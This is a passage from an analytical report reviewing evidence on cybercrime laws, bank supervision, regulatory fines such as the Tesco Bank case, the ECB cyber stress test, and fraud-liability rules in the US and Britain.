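The effect was negative in countries whose legal systems derive from German civil law. The interaction relative to English common law countries was −0.277 (p < 0.001), which implies that the Z-score fell by about 21% after a cybercrime law. The effect in common law countries was not significant (0.039, p = 0.405). Cumming and colleagues suggest that more rigid legal systems may make it harder for banks to adapt to new threats. They do not test this explanation, and their estimate for Scandinavian countries, which also have civil law, is strongly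 positive. Each group contains a limited number of countries, so a banking crisis that followed a few of the laws could have a large influence on the estimates.

Cybercrime laws also had less effect on the Z-score in countries with stricter capital requirements, tighter restrictions on banks' activities or more powerful supervisors. One plausible reason is that strict supervisors already make banks manage their risks, so a cybercrime law adds less. However, the study's measures of supervision are general and do not cover cybersecurity.

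The laws had a larger effect on bigger banks, which Cumming and colleagues attribute to those banks' greater resources for security. They describe the effect as weaker for state-owned banks, but their estimates indicate a stronger effect on both the Z-score (0.147, p = 0.070) and marginal expected shortfall (−0.053, p = 0.012).

### How certain the results are

The largest statistical concern is that Cumming and colleagues cluster their standard errors by bank. This allows for one bank's results being related from year to year but treats different banks in a country as independent. A cybercrime law applies to all of a country's banks at once, and those banks also share the same recessions and interest rates. The study therefore has much less independent evidence than 178,735 unrelated observations would provide.

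A textbook approximation shows how much this could matter. If each country has m banks, and the unexplained parts of their results have a correlation of r, standard errors should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

The sample averages about 152 banks per country. A within-country error correlation of only 0.02 would double the standard errors and raise the p-value for the basic Z-score result from 0.008 to about 0.19. The true correlation is unknown. The regressions on cyber incidents and losses do cluster standard errors by country, and their p-values are close to the usual 5% threshold.

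The placebo test partly addresses this concern, because it assigned random dates to whole countries and still produced nothing close to 0.135. But real laws often came in regional waves, as groups of countries harmonised their legislation. Random dates break up those waves, so the test may still understate the uncertainty.

The timing of the effect is also uneven. The study estimated a separate effect on the Z-score for each year:

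| Year relative to the law | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| 1 year after | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| 2 years after | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| 3 years after | 0.026 | 0.129 |
| 4 years after | 0.034 | 0.140 |
| 5 years after | 0.141 | 0.100 |

Only the estimate for the year of enactment is significant at the 5% level. For the two market measures, no later year has a p-value below 0.18. Because single-year estimates are less precise than a five-year average, these results cannot show whether the benefit lasted or disappeared. A gain in the same year as the law is also surprisingly fast if it depends on prosecutions or new security systems.

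The article defines the years marked with a plus sign as those before the law, but discusses them as those after it. The discussion is probably right, since it matches the article's graphs. If the definitions were right, the near-significant improvement would have come a year before the law.

Cumming and colleagues tested whether banking reforms could have caused the improvement. The basic estimate for the Z-score was 0.096 when they removed countries that carried out a major reform in the same year as the cybercrime law, and 0.103 when they removed countries with reforms in a five-year window. The stacked estimate was more sensitive, falling from 0.135 to 0.048. It remained significant, but the fall suggests that reforms, or other features of the countries that carried them out, account for much of the 0.135 estimate.

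They also found that most countries had passed their laws in response to international commitments, regional harmonisation or major cyber incidents. They argue that this makes reverse causation unlikely, because stable banks were not the reason for the laws. Laws passed after an incident raise a different problem, since banks may recover from a bad year with or without a new law. Excluding countries that had legislated after incidents, such as Nigeria and Singapore, reduced the basic estimate only slightly, to 0.019 (p = 0.036). The result also held when they left out the 2007–2009 financial crisis, added controls for bank regulation, or used another modern method for laws adopted at different times, which gave an estimate of 0.130. These checks make the direction of the result more credible, but they all cluster standard errors by bank.

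The study's test for moral hazard, meaning complacency among banks that feel protected by the law, is much less convincing. Cumming and colleagues had no direct measure of moral hazard, so they tested whether the law's effect differed in countries with deposit insurance, which is known to encourage risk-taking. They found no significant difference (0.024, p = 0.487). But deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails, so it is a poor guide to whether the bank relies on the police to stop hackers. About 91% of the observations also come from countries with deposit insurance, which leaves few from countries without it. Cumming and colleagues acknowledge that deposit insurance may be an imperfect proxy and do not rule out moral hazard.

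### The Budapest Convention and denial-of-service attacks

Counting attacks is a more direct way to test deterrence. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) counts distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. Attackers often forge the return addresses on this traffic, so the victim's replies scatter across the internet, where monitoring systems can detect them. Researchers can therefore count victims without relying on victims' reports.

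Hui and colleagues used data from 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They compared the number of victims per internet host before and after countries began enforcing the Budapest Convention. They controlled for national cybercrime laws, permanent differences between countries, worldwide changes from day to day and separate trends in each country. Their standard errors allow for correlated outcomes across countries.

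Hui and colleagues found that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. International cooperation made a large difference. Of the 23 countries that enforced the convention, 12 had made reservations, which exempt a country from particular provisions. According to HKUST (2017), Hui's university in Hong Kong, attacks fell by up to 68.7% in countries without reservations but did not fall in countries with them. Cumming and colleagues similarly found stronger effects in countries with more extradition treaties.

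The effect on attacks grew steadily, unlike the effect on bank stability. Hui and colleagues' coefficients imply that attacks fell by about 19% in the first year of enforcement and 67% in the fourth, although only early adopters had a fourth year in the data. In a separate difference-in-differences test, attacks fell by about 44% in countries that began enforcement in 2006, relative to countries that did not enforce the convention. The evidence on national laws was less consistent. Countries with more such laws had fewer attacks in the models covering all 106 countries, but the relationship was not significant in the 2006 test.

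Some of the attacks moved to countries that did not enforce the convention, where HKUST reports that attacks increased. Wang, Miller and Deng (2020), in *Driving Cybersecurity Policy Insights from Information on the Internet*, explain why this might happen. Attackers route their traffic through hijacked computers in several countries, and investigators need records from each country to trace it. Attackers are easier to find if every country on the route cooperates, so they are safer choosing victims or hijacked computers in countries outside the convention.

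Displacement could also bias the results for banks. If a cybercrime law pushes attackers towards countries without one, banks in those comparison countries become less stable, and a difference-in-differences analysis counts that decline as part of the law's benefit. The law may still help the country that passes it, but the worldwide gain would be smaller than the estimate.

### Other evidence on deterrence

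Earlier work found a similar effect in the countries where attacks originate. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, studied 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the Budapest Convention reduced attacks from a country by 15.81% to 24.77%.

Enforcement by one country alone appears less effective. *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects* found limited evidence that domestic enforcement deterred attacks within a country, and much stronger evidence that American enforcement increased attacks from abroad. Attacks also rose with unemployment in the United States, which suggests that many attackers had economic motives.

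Wang and colleagues describe research in which countries that joined the convention had fewer victims of denial-of-service attacks, but the remaining attacks were more severe, measured by the maximum traffic aimed at each victim. They suggest that the convention deterred minor attackers, while determined ones decided that a more serious attack was worth the risk of punishment. Fewer attacks therefore do not necessarily mean less harm to a bank, since one attack that stops payments for a day could do more harm than many small ones.

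Less formal attempts at deterrence have had mixed results. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven online advertising campaigns in which European police forces warned people at risk of getting involved in cybercrime. They found no clear reduction in denial-of-service attacks across six countries in 2021 and 2022.

More recent studies of companies and banks look beyond criminal law. *Global cybersecurity, cyber risks and firm value* (2025) found that companies had higher market values in countries with stronger national cybersecurity arrangements, especially where cyber risk was high. Investors may also favor these countries for other reasons. *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness* (Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues, 2026) examined banks whose supervisors became stricter because of cyberattacks, and concluded that the stricter supervision made the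 banks more stable during a later banking crisis. It found no similar effect in the 2008 financial crisis, before cybersecurity had become a priority for supervisors, or during the COVID-19 crisis, which did not start with weaknesses at banks.

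## Supervision and fines for banks' security in New York, Britain and the euro area

Banks' most detailed security duties usually come from their supervisors, as in Nigeria. New York's financial regulator requires specific security controls. The European Union also requires banks to test their defences and oversees their main technology suppliers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by contrast, fined Tesco Bank over a cyberattack under a general duty to take care.

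### New York: named controls and signed certificates

The New York Department of Financial Services enforces the state's 2017 cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, against the banks, insurers, mortgage companies and other financial firms it licenses. The department's slides in Privacy Security Academy's *NY DFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024) describe the regulation as the first of its kind in the United States and a model for many later federal and state rules.

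The department amended Part 500 in November 2023 and phased in the new duties over two years. The main dates below come from a compliance guide, Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026).

| In force from | Duties |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Notice of security incidents and ransom payments |
| April 2024 | Updated security policies, management of known vulnerabilities, staff training |
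| November 2024 | Oversight by the board and security chief, stricter encryption, tested plans for response and recovery |
| May 2025 | Automated vulnerability scans, reviews of staff access, stronger monitoring |
| November 2025 | Multi-factor authentication for everyone who uses the firm's systems, an inventory of technology assets |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the department has been paying particular attention to this control. Extra duties apply to the largest firms, defined as those that earn at least $20 million a year in New York and have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total annual revenue.

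Firms must report breaches within 72 hours, according to *The Cost of NYDFS Cybersecurity Noncompliance* by the security company HYPR. A firm that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours and explain its reasons within 30 days.

By 15 April each year, a firm must certify that it complied with Part 500 in the previous year or admit that it did not. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2023), both the security chief and the highest-ranking executive must sign. Signing gives both a personal reason to check the firm's defences and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

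The department can fine a firm for poor preparation. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) describes the department's August 2026 settlement with Order Express, a money transmitter. The company had not assessed its risks well enough to design a security programme, had not based its programme on an adequate assessment, and lacked written policies on system and network security. The department could have established all three violations without proving an intrusion.

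Larger penalties have followed actual incidents. Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage, which trades as Mr. Cooper, agreed in November 2026 to pay a total of $6.75 million. Rocket had acquired Nationstar the year before. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that the department had investigated a major breach at Mr. Cooper. Rocket's share was $2 million and Nationstar's $4.75 million, according to Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m*. Nationstar's penalty was more than three times the maximum fine under Article 61 of China's Cybersecurity Law.

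Rocket's settlement covered seven incidents between December 2019 and August 2021 in which criminals compromised business email. The company reported six of them only after the department's examiners asked. Without inspections, a firm can often evade a duty to report by hiding the breach. Rocket agreed to pay more than five years after the last incident, and such a delay weakens deterrence if managers expect to have left the company by then.

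A firm can also owe a penalty after a breach involving another company's software. In April 2026 the department announced a $2.25 million settlement with two Delta Dental insurance companies over a 2023 breach. They had used MOVEit, a file transfer tool, to exchange data with affiliates and customers. Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026) reports the department's finding that inadequate incident response procedures may have contributed to the breach.

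Part 500 also requires firms to keep their risk assessments up to date. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator said the launch of powerful new AI models can require a new assessment. New York's banks may therefore have to strengthen their defences when AI developers release such models.

### The European Union: testing, reporting and suppliers

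The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Banks must test the systems that support their critical functions at least once a year. Some banks, selected by supervisors, must also undergo a more demanding test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers by trying to break into live systems.

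DORA's reporting deadlines are shorter than New York's. A bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the second.

The Act also covers banks' technology suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and include certain terms in them, such as rights to inspect the supplier and end the contract. Because many banks depend on the same few suppliers, EU authorities can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. An AI developer could join the list if enough financial firms depended on its models.

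The authorities have limited powers over these suppliers. If a critical supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, they can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They cannot fine it for rejecting their security recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. DORA leaves fines on banks themselves to each member state, so the fine for the same lapse may differ between countries.

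### Britain: the Tesco Bank fine

In November 2016, attackers made thousands of unauthorised payments from Tesco Bank customers' accounts, most likely by using an algorithm to generate valid debit card numbers. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) reports that they took £2.26 million in 48 hours. The FCA fined the bank £16.4 million, more than seven times the amount stolen. *U.K. Cyber-Security Fine* (Srivastava, Pearce and Kaplan, 2018) describes this as the FCA's first fine for a cybersecurity breach.

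The FCA did not rely on a list of required controls. It applied a general principle that a firm must conduct its business with "due skill, care and diligence", and found that Tesco Bank had been negligent in four ways:

- **Card design:** The bank never intended its debit cards to work for a type of contactless payment that relies on magnetic-stripe data, but it failed to block such payments. They accounted for £2.24 million of the fraud. The bank had also issued cards with consecutive numbers, which made valid numbers easier to guess.
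- **Fraud checks:** The payment system accepted any expiry date in the future, even if it was not the date on the card. Another error meant that the fraud detection system did not check payments on 19,240 cards that the bank had already replaced.
- **Warnings:** Visa had warned the bank a year earlier about this kind of fraud in Brazil and the United States. The bank blocked the payments on its credit cards but not on its debit cards. Mastercard sent another warning five weeks before the attack.
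- **Response:** Staff emailed an inbox that nobody monitored at weekends, when they should have telephoned the analyst on call. The analyst learned of the attack 21 hours after it began. The bank's specialists then wrote a rule to block payments from Brazil, but they entered the euro's currency code where Brazil's country code belonged and did not notice for several hours.

None of these lapses required advanced technology to fix. The FCA accepted that banks cannot eliminate cybercrime, but it found that the warnings had made this attack foreseeable and preventable. The bank's own systems had stopped almost 80% of the unauthorised payments, and the FCA counted this in the bank's favour when setting the fine.

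The calculation started with the money in customers' accounts that the bank's failings had put at risk. The FCA divided the failings into three periods and gave each a weight for its length and seriousness:

| Period | Average balances at risk | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to early November 2015: flawed cards and checks | £58.5 million | 15% | £8.8 million |
| November 2015 to 4 November 2016: failure to act on warnings | £191.4 million | 40% | £76.6 million |
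| 5 to 9 November 2016: response to the attack | £307.6 million | 45% | £138.4 million |

The total was about £223.7 million. The FCA multiplied this by 15%, the rate for the second-highest of its five levels of seriousness, to get £33.6 million. It reduced the figure by 30% for the bank's cooperation and improvements, and by another 30% for settling early. The sum stolen was only one factor in the seriousness rating, so a bank with the same failings that lost less money could still have faced a large fine.

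The bank delayed posting most of the fraudulent payments, so it debited only £1,830 from 34 accounts, and it repaid those customers within days. Its own net loss was £700,000. If a bank counted only this direct loss as L in the earlier expression x + p(x)L, it would not spend £1 million on security to prevent the attack, even if it knew the attack was coming. The fine increases L to £17.1 million, which makes the spending worthwhile. The fine has this effect only if the bank expects the regulator to discover and penalise its failings.

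The bank's board had decided to accept up to £13 million of losses from external fraud that year, and the bank stayed within that limit despite the attack. The fine alone exceeded the limit. Customers had also suffered harm that the limit did not measure. The fraud line received 3,887 calls on the Sunday, against a forecast of 61, and about 94% of callers gave up waiting. One of them, a 74-year-old who feared their life savings had gone, called 11 times.

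### The European Central Bank's cyber stress test

Supervisors can influence security spending through tests as well as fines. In March 2023 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would test how well the euro area's largest banks could recover from a cyberattack. All 109 banks under its direct supervision took part in 2024. They answered a 395-item questionnaire about a scenario in which an attacker had disabled their critical systems. Supervisors examined 28 of the banks more closely, with inspections and a live test of whether they could restore systems from backups.

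The ECB did not publish results for individual banks, and it promised that the test would have no direct effect on the capital they had to hold. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used the test to study whether closer examination alone makes banks spend more on security. The test does not fully isolate that effect, because the ECB included the findings in its yearly review of each bank, which can lead to higher capital requirements.

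Abidi and colleagues had confidential data for 2019 to 2024. They left out 2022, because some banks reported that year's figures after the announcement, and used the 96 banks with complete records. They first estimated how much a bank would normally spend on security given its finances, staffing, technology and past attacks:

log(spending) = bank effect + year effect + effect of the bank's characteristics + gap

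Abidi and colleagues averaged each bank's gap between actual and expected spending over 2020 and 2021, and classed banks below the median as "laggards". They compared the change in laggards' spending after the announcement with the change at other banks.

Average security spending across all the banks rose by about 45% after the announcement. Laggards increased their spending by about 81% relative to the others. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 202%, so the study provides good evidence of an increase but only a rough estimate of its size. In the unadjusted averages, laggards spent about 53% as much as other banks before the announcement. Their spending then doubled while the other banks' rose by 15%, which almost closed the gap.

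It is harder to establish that the stress test caused the increase. DORA became law shortly before the announcement, and banks had until January 2025 to prepare for it. Banks with weak security would also have had more work to do to comply. Abidi and colleagues write that they know of no institutional mechanism likely to have affected laggards differently at the same time, but DORA is a plausible one.

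Because the equation includes a bank effect, the gap that defines laggards measures how far a bank's spending departed from its own usual level. Some laggards' spending may therefore have dipped temporarily in 2020 and 2021 and recovered without the ECB's help. Abidi and colleagues found no difference in trends before the announcement, but they tested this on the same years that determined which banks were laggards.

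Results for the most extreme banks fit either explanation. When the researchers compared the quarter of banks with the lowest gaps to the quarter with the highest, the estimated relative increase was almost sixfold. They found no significant difference between the two middle quarters. The banks furthest behind may have responded most to the test. But banks selected for unusually low or high spending also tend to move back towards normal afterwards, even without a test.

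Abidi and colleagues attribute much of the increase to close supervision, but their evidence that closer scrutiny produces more spending is suggestive at best. Among banks that received more severe findings or more queries about their data, laggards' spending rose by about 90% relative to other banks. Among the remaining banks, the estimate was about 21% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is not significant either (p is about 0.18 on the published standard errors). When the researchers divided banks by the severity of findings alone, the estimates were much closer, at about 96% and 79%.

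The study mainly measures spending, but it also has data on breaches. After the announcement, the number of significant attacks that laggards reported fell by about half relative to other banks (coefficient −0.681, p < 0.05). Banks report these attacks themselves, and Abidi and colleagues acknowledge that the stress test may have changed what banks reported. Other measures of harm do not confirm that laggards improved more. Average losses from attacks fell by 34% at laggards and by 67% at other banks, although the difference was not statistically significant. Average recovery times increased in both groups, which is disappointing because the stress test was about recovery.

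Banks also cut the number of critical systems that had reached the end of their supported life by about a third, which should reduce their exposure. Abidi and colleagues report a 41% fall, but their coefficient of −0.412 implies 34%. The estimate covers all the banks, and the researchers found no significant difference between laggards and the rest.

Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues suggest in *Can Supervisory Scrutiny Discipline Cyber Risk?* that targeted scrutiny could also help in areas such as AI governance, where risks change quickly and publishing a firm's weaknesses could help attackers, but their study offers no direct evidence of this. The ECB already had experienced supervisors, legal powers to inspect banks and several years of comparable spending data. A new regulator of AI developers would need to build or borrow equivalents.

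### Attacked banks in the 2023 crisis

Supervision after a cyberattack may also make a bank safer in ways unrelated to computer security. Cuadros-Solas and colleagues found that during the banking crisis of 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw money from several American banks, shares in banks that had previously suffered cyberattacks performed better than those of other banks. They attribute this to the stricter supervision described earlier, which they say led these banks to adopt more cautious strategies and so left them less exposed to the weaknesses behind the crisis.

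In this account, the benefit comes from financial caution, and the study does not show that the attacked banks became harder to hack. The benefit also depends on supervisors who can influence a bank's whole business, so a regulator with authority only over cybersecurity might not produce it. Attackers do not choose banks at random, so the attacked banks may have differed from the others in ways that also helped them in 2023.

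### When more security spending can make a bank weaker

Anand, Duley and Gai (2026), in *Cybersecurity and financial stability*, question the assumption that banks always spend too little on security. In their theoretical model, security spending makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it uses money that could have earned a return and strengthened the bank's finances. The spending therefore leaves the bank less able to absorb losses if an attack does succeed.

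The trade-off can be written in a simplified form as

chance of surviving an attack = q + (1 − q)r

where q is the chance of stopping the attack and r is the chance of surviving one that succeeds. Suppose q is 90% and r is 80%, so the bank survives 98% of attacks. If extra security spending raises q to 92% but reduces r to 70%, the bank survives only 97.6%. These numbers are illustrative, and for most large banks security is probably too small a share of total spending to weaken their finances this much.

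Whether banks spend too much or too little in the model depends on how a successful attack would cause them to fail:

- **Panic:** An attack leads creditors to withdraw their money, and the bank runs out of cash. Banks spend too little on security in this case, because they ignore the harm to others when payments and lending stop.
- **Insolvency:** An attack causes losses that the bank cannot absorb. Banks spend too much on preventing attacks and keep too little financial strength to survive them.

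The bank's creditors affect how much it spends on security. If they fear a panic, they see more security as making repayment more likely and accept a lower interest rate. With cheaper debt, the bank gains more from investing its money elsewhere, so it cuts back on security. If creditors fear insolvency, they worry more about the loss of resilience and demand a higher rate. The bank then spends more on security so that it can repay them.

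A fine that raises security spending would help in the first case and could do harm in the second. Anand and colleagues propose taxes and subsidies that raise no net revenue and encourage either protection or resilience, depending on which is lacking. Regulators would need to know which kind of failure is more likely, and they cannot determine that for a particular bank from the model.

The model also considers banks that share technology. If an attacker can reach all of them through the least secure one, regulators should concentrate on the weakest banks, as the ECB's test appears to have done. If one bank's strong defences can protect the whole group, regulators should instead encourage the most capable bank to spend more.

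## Rules that make banks repay customers for fraud

Britain and the United States fine banks for poor security and also make them repay many customers who lose money to fraud. These repayment rules are the closest thing in banking to operator liability.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) reported that, in the early 1990s, federal rules made American banks refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks, by contrast, denied that their systems were ever at fault and told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. A bank clerk stole £8,600 from one woman from Hastings by issuing an extra card for her account and making 43 withdrawals. The bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.

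The courts supported the American approach. In *Judd v. Citibank*, a customer denied making several withdrawals, and the bank replied that its systems were infallible. The judge rejected this argument because no customer could disprove it, according to Anderson's 1994 follow-up paper, *Liability and Computer Security*.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) reports that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong, became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud. American banks also spent less on security than European banks, but more effectively.

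The lower spending is surprising, since a bank that has to pay for fraud has more reason to prevent it. One explanation, from Anderson's 1994 paper, is that British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs largely so that they could point to it when fighting claims. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, and in riskier areas such as New York they used cameras to settle disputes. British bankers predicted an avalanche of false claims if they adopted the American rule, but false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

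In the earlier expression x + p(x)L, all security spending makes a breach less likely. But if some of that spending only helps the bank win disputes, making the bank liable could reduce both total spending and fraud. Total spending, which Abidi and colleagues used to study the ECB's stress test, is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a bank protects its customers.

Rejecting complaints also deprived British banks of information. Anderson noted in 1993 that they kept no central records of complaints, so they could not monitor patterns of fraud. He added that dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught. In June 1992 a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals. The official figure later rose to one in 34,000 because of pressure from a lawsuit, and Anderson guessed that the rate was about one in 10,000.

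Anderson's evidence was mostly qualitative. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied victims' statements and searched the literature. He was also working as an expert for hundreds of customers suing British banks, which gave him unusual access but meant he was not neutral in the dispute. The three papers do not compare fraud rates between countries, and the claim about spending relies mainly on who bought the PIN hardware, not on banks' security budgets.

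The explanation also came after the observation. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled that the low American spending had puzzled him until 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that favourable liability rules had made British banks lazy. Liability is a plausible explanation, but other differences between the two countries' banks could also account for the gap in spending.

### American consumers: Regulation E

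The American rules for consumers are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. They limit what a customer can lose to an unauthorised electronic transfer, and the limit depends on how quickly the customer reports it:

| When the customer reports | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or code is lost or stolen | $50 |
| After two business days | $500 |
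| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented |

The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, does not raise the limits on the customer's liability. Customers therefore have to do little except report fraud promptly, which is easy and lets the bank stop further theft.

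Regulation E does not cover customers who are tricked into sending money themselves, because they authorised the payment. *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reported that the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined in July 2026 to make banks bear these losses. The majority supported giving banks more time before they release deposited funds.

### American businesses: Article 4A

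Business accounts come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states have enacted. Its drafters wanted precise rules so that banks and businesses could predict and insure their losses. Businesses were already sending more than a trillion dollars a day by wire. The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) explains how Article 4A allocates the loss from an unauthorised transfer:

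1. The bank bears the loss unless it can shift it, and must refund the money with interest.
2. The bank can shift the loss to the customer by showing that someone with authority to act for the customer made the order.
3. The bank can also shift the loss if it and the customer had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith.
4. The customer can then shift the loss back by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own staff, equipment or information.

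A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available. If a customer turns down a reasonable procedure and accepts in writing the risk of a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

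This test resembles negligence, but the bank must prove that its security was reasonable, whereas Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act puts the burden of proof on the customer. If the bank passes the test, Article 4A is much harsher on the customer than Regulation E, because the customer can lose everything the thief took. A business whose computer was infected can rarely prove that the thief got the password elsewhere, and it bears the loss even if the infection was not its fault.

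### How a court judged one bank's security

Patco was a small building company in Maine that used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments on Fridays, from computers in its own office, and the largest was $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves who had the login details of a Patco employee made six transfers to people the company had never paid before:

| Date | Transfer | Running total |
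|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $56,594.00 | $56,594.00 |
| 8 May | $115,620.26 | $172,214.26 |
| 11 May | $99,068.00 | $271,282.26 |
| 12 May | $91,959.00 | $363,241.26 |
| 13 May | $113,647.00 | $476,888.26 |
| 14 May | $111,963.00 | $588,851.26 |

The bank's software scored the risk of each transaction from 0 to 1,000. Patco's usual scores were between 10 and 214, but the first theft scored 790, partly because it came from an unfamiliar device. Nobody at the bank was reading the scores. Patco found out only because some transfers went to invalid account numbers and bounced. The bank mailed a notice to the home of one of the company's principals, who received it on the evening of 13 May, and Patco telephoned the bank the next morning. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

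Ocean Bank had bought its supplier's premium security package, designed to ask customers extra security questions when a transaction looked suspicious. But in June 2008 the bank lowered the amount that automatically triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco had to answer them for every payment. This gave malicious software on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers. It also made the package's risk scores almost useless, because a high score only triggered questions the customer had to answer anyway.

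A federal district court ruled that this security was commercially reasonable, but the First Circuit reversed that ruling in July 2012. It found that the bank had increased the risk of fraud by asking the questions so often, and had then failed to check suspicious transactions or warn customers about them, although it could have done both. The judges stressed that these failures together, rather than any single one, made the security unreasonable. They also objected to the $1 threshold because the bank had applied it to all customers, while Article 4A requires attention to each customer's circumstances.

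According to Orrick's *First Circuit Holds Bank May Be Liable For Customer Losses* (2012), no federal appeals court had previously considered a bank's liability for customer funds lost through a breach of its security. The First Circuit case shows that judges can assess technical security in detail, down to a single badly chosen setting. The judges could draw on federal regulators' 2005 guidance on online banking, which warned that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions, and on the warning signs recorded by the bank's own software.

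The case also shows the drawbacks of relying on courts. Two courts reached opposite conclusions from largely undisputed facts. More than three years after the thefts, the appeals court still did not settle who would pay. It sent the case back and left open what duties Patco had under Article 4A. A scan of Patco's computers had found traces of malicious software but deleted the key needed to learn what the software had stolen. If the bank's security had been reasonable, Patco would have struggled to prove that the thieves did not get the login details from its own computers.

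Ocean Bank's contract limited the bank's liability to cases of gross negligence and capped it at six months of fees. Article 4A generally bars a bank and its customer from changing their rights by agreement. Without this rule, banks could use their standard terms to avoid liability.

### Britain: repayment after a scam

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending money. Examples include fake investments, sellers who never deliver, and callers who pretend to be from the bank. Before then, most large banks repaid some victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms returned 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

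The rule applies to individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money between British accounts, in most cases through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. The sending firm must normally repay the customer within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money. On a £100,000 loss, each firm pays £42,500 and the customer bears the remaining £15,000, unless the sending firm chooses to repay more.

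The equal split gave receiving firms a reason to close accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money. These firms had generally paid nothing before, even under the voluntary code. Relative to the total value of payments they received, the worst of these firms took in around 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best.

The main exceptions are:

- **Lack of caution:** A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring warnings or failing to report the scam promptly.
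- **Small losses:** The sending firm can deduct up to £100 from each claim.
- **Payments outside the rule:** It does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, payments for unlawful purposes, or ordinary disputes with a seller.

Firms cannot use the caution exception or the £100 deduction against a customer whose vulnerability made the scam materially harder to avoid.

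### How much customers get back

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, reports that firms returned £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, so the average repayment was about £1,050. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

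The 88% figure leaves out claims that firms judged to be outside the rule. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the regulator hired to evaluate the policy, included them and found that firms returned 65% of losses, up from 54% before the rule. This fairer comparison over time shows a moderate improvement.

The rule leaves firms considerable room for judgment, and a customer's chance of repayment still depends heavily on the firm. Firms returned between 21% and 94% of losses, although some of this variation reflects how they record claims. One firm used the caution exception in more than a quarter of cases, while others never used it. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

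### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics compared scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year of the rule. After allowing for seasonal changes, it estimated that losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. Scam payments fell from an average of about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Losses per £1 million sent through Faster Payments fell from £181 to £116.

The rule affected every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and relied partly on differences between firms. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced them by at most 23%. The firms that stood to pay most therefore improved most, although, as with the ECB's laggards, some of this improvement might have happened anyway.

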